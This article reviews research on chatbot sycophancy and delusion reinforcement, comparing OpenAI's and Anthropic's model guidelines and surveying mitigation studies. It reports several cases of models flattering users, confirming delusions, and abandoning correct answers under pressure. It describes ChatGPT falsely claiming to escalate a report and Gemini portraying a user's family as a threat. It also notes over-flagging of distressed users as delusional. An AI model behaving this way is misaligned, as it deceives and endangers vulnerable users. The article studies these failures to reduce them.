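People may also want support rather than an assessment, as when a son shares the eulogy he has written for his father. The chatbot can comfort him without making any claim about the quality of the writing, and if it is unclear what he wants, it can ask. Users who openly request one side of an argument know that they aren't getting a verdict, so the chatbot's agreement can't mislead them in the same way. The danger is that a chatbot guesses that someone wants agreement and supplies it without saying so. A request can also outlast its purpose, for instance if a stored note reading "prefers encouragement" still affects the replies months later, when the son asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

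### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The table compares how OpenAI's current Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 address flattery, honesty, autonomy and variety of opinion.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Take a particular side on request, but don't guess at one from what the user seems to want to hear | Don't flatter, and don't try to maximize engagement or reliance |
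| Honesty | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Almost never lie, even to be kind, and don't mislead by selective framing |
| Autonomy | Help people to understand, choose and act for themselves | Respect people's choices, including ones that Claude would not make |
| Variety of opinion | Approach questions objectively by default | Give balanced information on contested questions, and be wary of making the world more uniform |

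OpenAI's rule on flattery, summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), comes close to the opposite-user test. Anyone can run this test by checking whether the answer changes when the user hints at the opposite view. But OpenAI also wants its models to read people better. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as instructions. That skill would also help a model work out what a person would like to hear.

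In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model that aims at immediate approval fails people where they most need help, while one that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. OpenAI says the model should consider how people might respond if they had relevant information or more time to think, without treating its prediction as a decision they have already made. For example, it may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but the choice to send it remains theirs.

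According to 日本時事新聞, the new rules on memory require the model to carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations but distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. In the case of the man with the mould, a system that followed this rule would not store his guess as a fact.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. When OpenAI cut guidance on style in its latest revision, it removed instructions to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz thinks removing them was a mistake because they are more than matters of style. Anthropic wants Claude to be a wise and virtuous agent that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. Outsiders can test a rule more easily than a virtue, but a rule may not cover unforeseen cases, such as several of the hard ones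 above.

Part of the difference concerns who should decide what is good for people. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. It has them follow a chain of command instead, citing human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and sets a correspondingly high standard of honesty. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company bases that standard partly on ordinary human ethics and partly on Claude's position and influence in society.

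A smaller difference concerns the model's own opinions. In OpenAI's 2025 version, one approved reply to a question about affirmative action was that the chatbot had no opinion on it. Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. The acknowledgement seems the better policy, since researchers keep measuring slants in models' answers and it at least warns the user that a slant may be there, whether or not a chatbot can have opinions.

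Neither document guarantees how a chatbot will behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec. In the company's tests against earlier rules, GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. These figures combine rules on many subjects, so a model could score well overall and still flatter its users.

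## Methods tested for disagreeing without dismissing the user

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be honest without lecturing people, but developers also need methods for building models that do this. Researchers and companies have tried changing the text a model reads, how it disagrees, and the model itself. Most tests check only what the chatbot writes. A few also check whether people changed their minds and whether they wanted to continue the conversation.

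### Rewording the user's message

The simplest method is to change the user's message before the model answers it. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that a model's sycophancy depends on the type of message, the message's perspective and how certain the user sounds. According to the Associated Press (2026), their working paper shows that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question.

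In the mould case, "the mould is making me ill" would become "is the mould making me ill?" His sister's message that the mould is harmless would become much the same question, so the chatbot would have less of either person's opinion to follow. But the model still reads the earlier messages, which the conversion doesn't change. The role a company gives its chatbot may also matter, since researchers at Northeastern University found that a chatbot's sycophancy varied with its relationship to the user.

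### Corrections that fade

An instruction to disagree may work for only a few turns. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran tests in which simulated users kept returning to delusional claims. In some runs, Luthra told the model at the fourth turn to be honest. In others, he told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or had it assess its own behaviour partway through. Each intervention made the model disagree openly, but it drifted back to agreement within a few turns once the user resumed the original claims.

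When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the model criticized them correctly, so its failure to object was not due to a lack of knowledge. He suspects that the model's earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction. This would fit the chat logs in which chatbots' delusional messages predicted more delusional messages. Luthra has not tested this explanation, and most of the runs used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

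*Lost in Delusion* compares more methods, testing seven additions to the ordinary instructions on four models that anyone can download. Six additions had the model do extra work and read the result before each reply, and the seventh was a fixed safety instruction. The simulated users were 30 characters that combined features of 40 reported cases. Each had two versions, one deluded and distressed and the other only distressed, and both became more distressed over 16 turns.

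| Addition | Confirmation of delusions | Odds of pointing the user to help |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | No significant reduction | × 1.88 |
| Assess whether the user is deluded | No significant reduction | No clear change |
| Write advice on how to reply | No significant reduction | No clear change |
| Assess distress and write advice | No significant reduction | × 1.71 |
| Assess delusion and write advice | Significant reduction | × 1.91 |
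| Summarize the conversation | Somewhat more confirmation | × 0.61 |
| Fixed safety instruction | No significant reduction | × 1.71 |

Of the methods tested, only a check for delusions combined with written advice made the models confirm delusions significantly less. Assessing distress reduced by 64 per cent the odds that a reply would enable harm, but not when the user was deluded. In the last four turns, when users mentioned harming themselves or others, the models rated at least 88 per cent of the deluded users' messages as moderately distressed, but some models still did little about the distress.

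Even the successful method depends on the model detecting a delusion, and one of the four models, OLMo-3-7B, missed 80 per cent of the deluded messages. The simulated users also reacted to each reply, so conversations under different instructions went in different directions, which may explain some of the differences in results.

### A review in a fresh context

If earlier agreement makes a chatbot less likely to disagree later, a copy that hasn't seen the conversation may judge the user's claim better. Software could extract the claim and its evidence, send them to the copy in a new conversation without the user's opinion or the chatbot's praise, and give the verdict to the original chatbot before its next reply.

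Luthra's results support using a fresh copy of the chatbot to review claims, because the model criticized isolated claims well. They don't show that the original chatbot would act on the copy's verdict for longer than it followed an instruction to be honest. The software might have to repeat the review every few turns, or have the fresh copy check each reply before the user sees it.

It also matters what the software passes to the fresh copy. The summaries in *Lost in Delusion* made things worse, probably because they repeated the delusion to the model. But if the software removes too much, the fresh copy won't receive important facts, such as that the man with the mould has asthma. A good test would compare passing on a bare claim, a claim with its evidence, and a full summary, and would follow the conversation for at least ten turns after the review.

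Starting a new chat is a cruder version of the same idea. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, recommends that companies encourage users to do this, after analysing more than a million words of the exchange in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. A new chat would help less if the chatbot's memory carried the delusion over or the user pasted it back in.

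### How therapists respond to delusions

*Lost in Delusion* uses the term non-collusive empathy, which comes from clinical guidance. It means acknowledging what a person with a delusion is going through without endorsing the belief, and turning the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. For example, if a woman tells a therapist that her neighbours are poisoning her, the therapist will usually neither agree nor try to prove her wrong. They may ask what she has noticed, how frightened she is and whether she is eating and sleeping, and only later suggest there could be another explanation. Psychiatrists on acute wards also question such beliefs only cautiously, because a direct attack can make patients defensive and damage the relationship that treatment depends on.

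The best evidence for disagreeing without dismissing the person comes from trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which therapist and patient examine the belief together. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln pooled 19 trials in *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect on delusions?* (2015). The therapy reduced delusions by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than usual care did, but it had no clear advantage over other psychological treatments. The trials tested whole courses of treatment by trained people, so we can't tell from them how much the non-dismissive approach contributed or whether it would work in a chatbot's replies.

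Some models can disagree with users without dismissing them. In *Lost in Delusion*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies to deluded users. The figure was 41 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61 per cent for the three smaller models. When the user was distressed but not deluded, the figure was below 6 per cent for every model.

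Among the weaker models' replies that validated a deluded user's emotions, 73 to 81 per cent also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. A chatbot can say "that sounds terrifying" to the woman who fears poison without agreeing that her neighbours are poisoning her. Accepting the user's premise for several turns in a row was associated with fewer attempts to get the user help, but only when the user was deluded.

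Of the two safer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher for dismissing emotions than GPT-5.5 (0.71 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). Human raters agreed only weakly on what counts as dismissive, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

One objection to giving chatbots a therapist's technique comes from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Induced Psychosis*, a 2025 investigation by Tim Hua. The commenter doesn't want a model that also does scientific work to be trained to push back "only a little" so as not to offend. On this view, such training teaches a model to manage people instead of telling them what it thinks. The objection has some merit, because a therapist's restraint is part of a treatment the patient has usually agreed to, and the therapist can say more in later sessions. A chatbot may never hear from the person again. It could reduce the problem by stating its doubt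 plainly once and using the gentler questions afterwards.

### Disagreeing with people who are not deluded

Researchers have tested ways of disagreeing with real people about political opinions and personal dilemmas. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* randomly assigned 1,983 Americans to a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Each conversation lasted up to four rounds of messages. The table uses the chatbot that played a member of the participant's own party and agreed as the baseline for the other three.

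| Chatbot | Preference for own party over the other (0–100 ratings) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Willingness to have such discussions again (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Participants' own positions did not become measurably more moderate or more extreme, but their views of other people changed. An agreeable opponent made participants like the other party more and think its members' positions were closer to their own. A dissenting ally reduced polarization mainly by making participants like their own party less, which some people would not consider an improvement. The result for the opponent who disagreed is doubtful because it disappeared when the researchers included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

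At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered again, and nearly all the differences had disappeared. People whose ally had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own views, but their feelings about the parties no longer differed from those of the other participants. A company could hardly use this method unless its chatbot pretended to belong to a party.

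In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested three versions of a chatbot with 1,035 American adults. Two versions argued against the participant's view on subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One of these was firm and direct, while the other asked questions and showed more acceptance of different views. The third version talked about something unrelated to politics.

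People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than people who talked about something else. The receptive version also made participants feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them, more aware of the limits of their knowledge, and more willing to talk again with people or chatbots with opposing opinions. The chatbot did this without giving up its position. In replying to the man with the mould, a receptive chatbot might ask what made him suspect the mould and agree that his doctor should have listened, but still say that the mould is unlikely to explain his tiredness.

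People seem to trust a chatbot less when it always opposes them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* found this even though the chatbot that always opposed participants changed the most minds. Because it contradicted whatever they said, participants had good reason not to treat its objections as an independent judgement.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, studied private decisions with no correct answer. They gave 31 people in South Korea three dilemmas, such as whether to tell an engaged friend that their partner has been unfaithful. Each participant discussed each dilemma with a different version of GPT-4o: one praised their choice, one left everything up to them, and one raised points on both sides.

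Participants changed their choice in only 3 of 93 conversations. Their confidence rose by 9.0 points out of 100 after praise, 8.4 after the noncommittal replies and 4.7 after the balanced ones. They also answered seven-point questions about dogmatism, where a higher score means more open-minded. They averaged 5.2 after the balanced replies, 4.3 after the noncommittal replies and 4.1 after praise. The researchers asked these questions only after each conversation, so it is unclear whether the balanced replies made people more open-minded or the other replies made them less so.

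The balanced chatbot made people uncomfortable at first, and some of its questions felt confrontational, but many later said that their reasoning became clearer. Most participants found the noncommittal chatbot insincere, although it respected their right to decide. Others took its silence as approval. Praise ended some conversations early. One participant said that after a few exchanges there was "no need to talk anymore". People who had already made up their minds tended to want reassurance, while those who were unsure preferred to hear objections.

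These experiments suggest that chatbots can disagree without driving people away if they listen and ask questions. None shows that the benefits last through months of use. Participants in Ryu and colleagues' experiment discussed imaginary dilemmas, and people may be less tolerant of challenges to their own plans.

### Training and product changes

Myra Cheng, whose experiments measured how approving replies affect quarrels, told the Associated Press that companies might have to retrain their models because sycophancy is so deeply embedded in them. Training can also create sycophancy. In its account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that the model had to pass before release. The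 company first changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version.

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026, cited in *Lost in Delusion*), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to give warmer replies and then asked them factual and medical questions. An earlier version reports that the error rates of five models rose by 10 to 30 percentage points after this training. The warm models were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Training models to sound cold did not have this effect, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the errors.

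The training examples rewarded warmth without also rewarding accuracy, so this does not show that a chatbot has to be cold to be right. *Lost in Delusion* suggests that models may need examples that comfort a distressed person without endorsing their belief, and offers its own simulated conversations as a possible source.

Another method changes the model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers compare the activity when the model keeps a correct answer with the activity when it gives in to the user, then shift the activity toward the first pattern. Applying this shift all the time can make good answers worse, so *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) adds a gate that applies it only when the user's pressure seems to be changing the answer. The hard part is making the gate still let the answer change when a doctor supplies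 a new test result.

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress in October 2025, with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reports that clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies to difficult mental health conversations from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of their ratings. OpenAI also began to suggest breaks during long sessions, show more crisis hotlines and pass sensitive conversations to safer models.

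Such a route to help has to exist in the system itself, whatever the chatbot writes. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it told him that it was escalating the matter for review by OpenAI, which Adler says was false. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages when applied to the transcript afterwards. A system that acted on such flags could have interrupted the exchange without relying on the chatbot to detect the problem.

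OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days because many of them protested, and retired it in February 2026. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o when researchers used the same chat interface as ordinary users. The retirement therefore probably removed a riskier model, but nobody has shown how many people it protected.

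### How newer models respond to pressure

Models now differ greatly in how they respond to the same kind of pressure. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which a user kept repeating one false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed the statement in between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of their replies. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, so a user who stopped after a reply that accepted it would have left with the false answer.

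Objections seem to work better than bare repetition. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarizes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about climate change. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only ChatGPT gave way. It stopped correcting him after he said he was a scientist. Luthra found no clear effect of a user's seniority, but both tests were small.

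Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how a conversation's history affects chatbots' replies to Lee, a simulated user with delusions. The safer models became more cautious as the chats grew longer, while Grok and Gemini did worst, according to 404 Media. When Lee asked for a letter to explain the conversations to his family, Gemini warned that they would "respond with fear, not understanding". This reply presented the people best placed to help him as a threat. Nicholls told Futurism that reinforcing delusions is a "preventable" failure, and the differences between models support this.

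A model that avoids sycophancy in its own conversations may still fail to correct it in a conversation it takes over. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that gave models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Opus 4.5 had scored far better than its predecessor when it handled the whole conversation itself. Anthropic attributes Haiku's lead to training that emphasized pushback, which its testers sometimes found excessive. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these figures are more useful for comparing the two kinds of test than for choosing a chatbot today.

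### The costs of disagreement

People who dislike being challenged can avoid correction by switching to a more agreeable chatbot. Cheng and colleagues argue that users' preference for sycophantic replies gives companies a reason to keep them, and the protests over GPT-4o show that companies do face this pressure. But the most agreeable style may not always be the most engaging. Some participants saw no need to continue after being praised, and the receptive chatbot made people more willing to continue than the blunt one did. A company that measures only the rating of each reply would also miss users who complain about an objection at first but are grateful for it a few days later.

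False alarms are harder to measure. In *Lost in Delusion*, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labelled as delusional 62 per cent of messages from users who were only distressed. Someone who is grieving or has just lost a job could then get a reply meant for a person with psychosis. The test's comparison conversations contained no unusual beliefs that were true, so a model could do well by treating every unusual belief as a symptom.

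Psychiatrists call it the Martha Mitchell effect when a clinician mistakes a patient's true claim for a delusion. Mitchell, who was married to President Nixon's former attorney general, said in the early 1970s that people around Nixon were breaking the law. Many dismissed her as unstable, but the Watergate investigations showed that she had been largely right. A fair test of a chatbot would include users whose former partner really is following them, and amateurs whose odd-looking proof is correct. It would count how often the chatbot asks for evidence before it suggests an explanation.

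Nearly all the results on delusions are limited because they come from simulated users. In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with his simulated characters but poorly in Spiral-Bench, another test whose character is curious and overeager. The same model can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the simulated character. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found large differences between the ordinary chat interface and the programming interface that researchers normally use for automated tests.

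Simulated users also can't benefit from a good reply, because they follow instructions to hold on to the delusion or grow more distressed. A real person might calm down, ring a friend or close the app in anger. *Lost in Delusion* reports which replies avoid confirming a delusion, but not whether those replies would help a person recover. Finding out would require a study of real patients, with clinicians who could step in if someone got worse.
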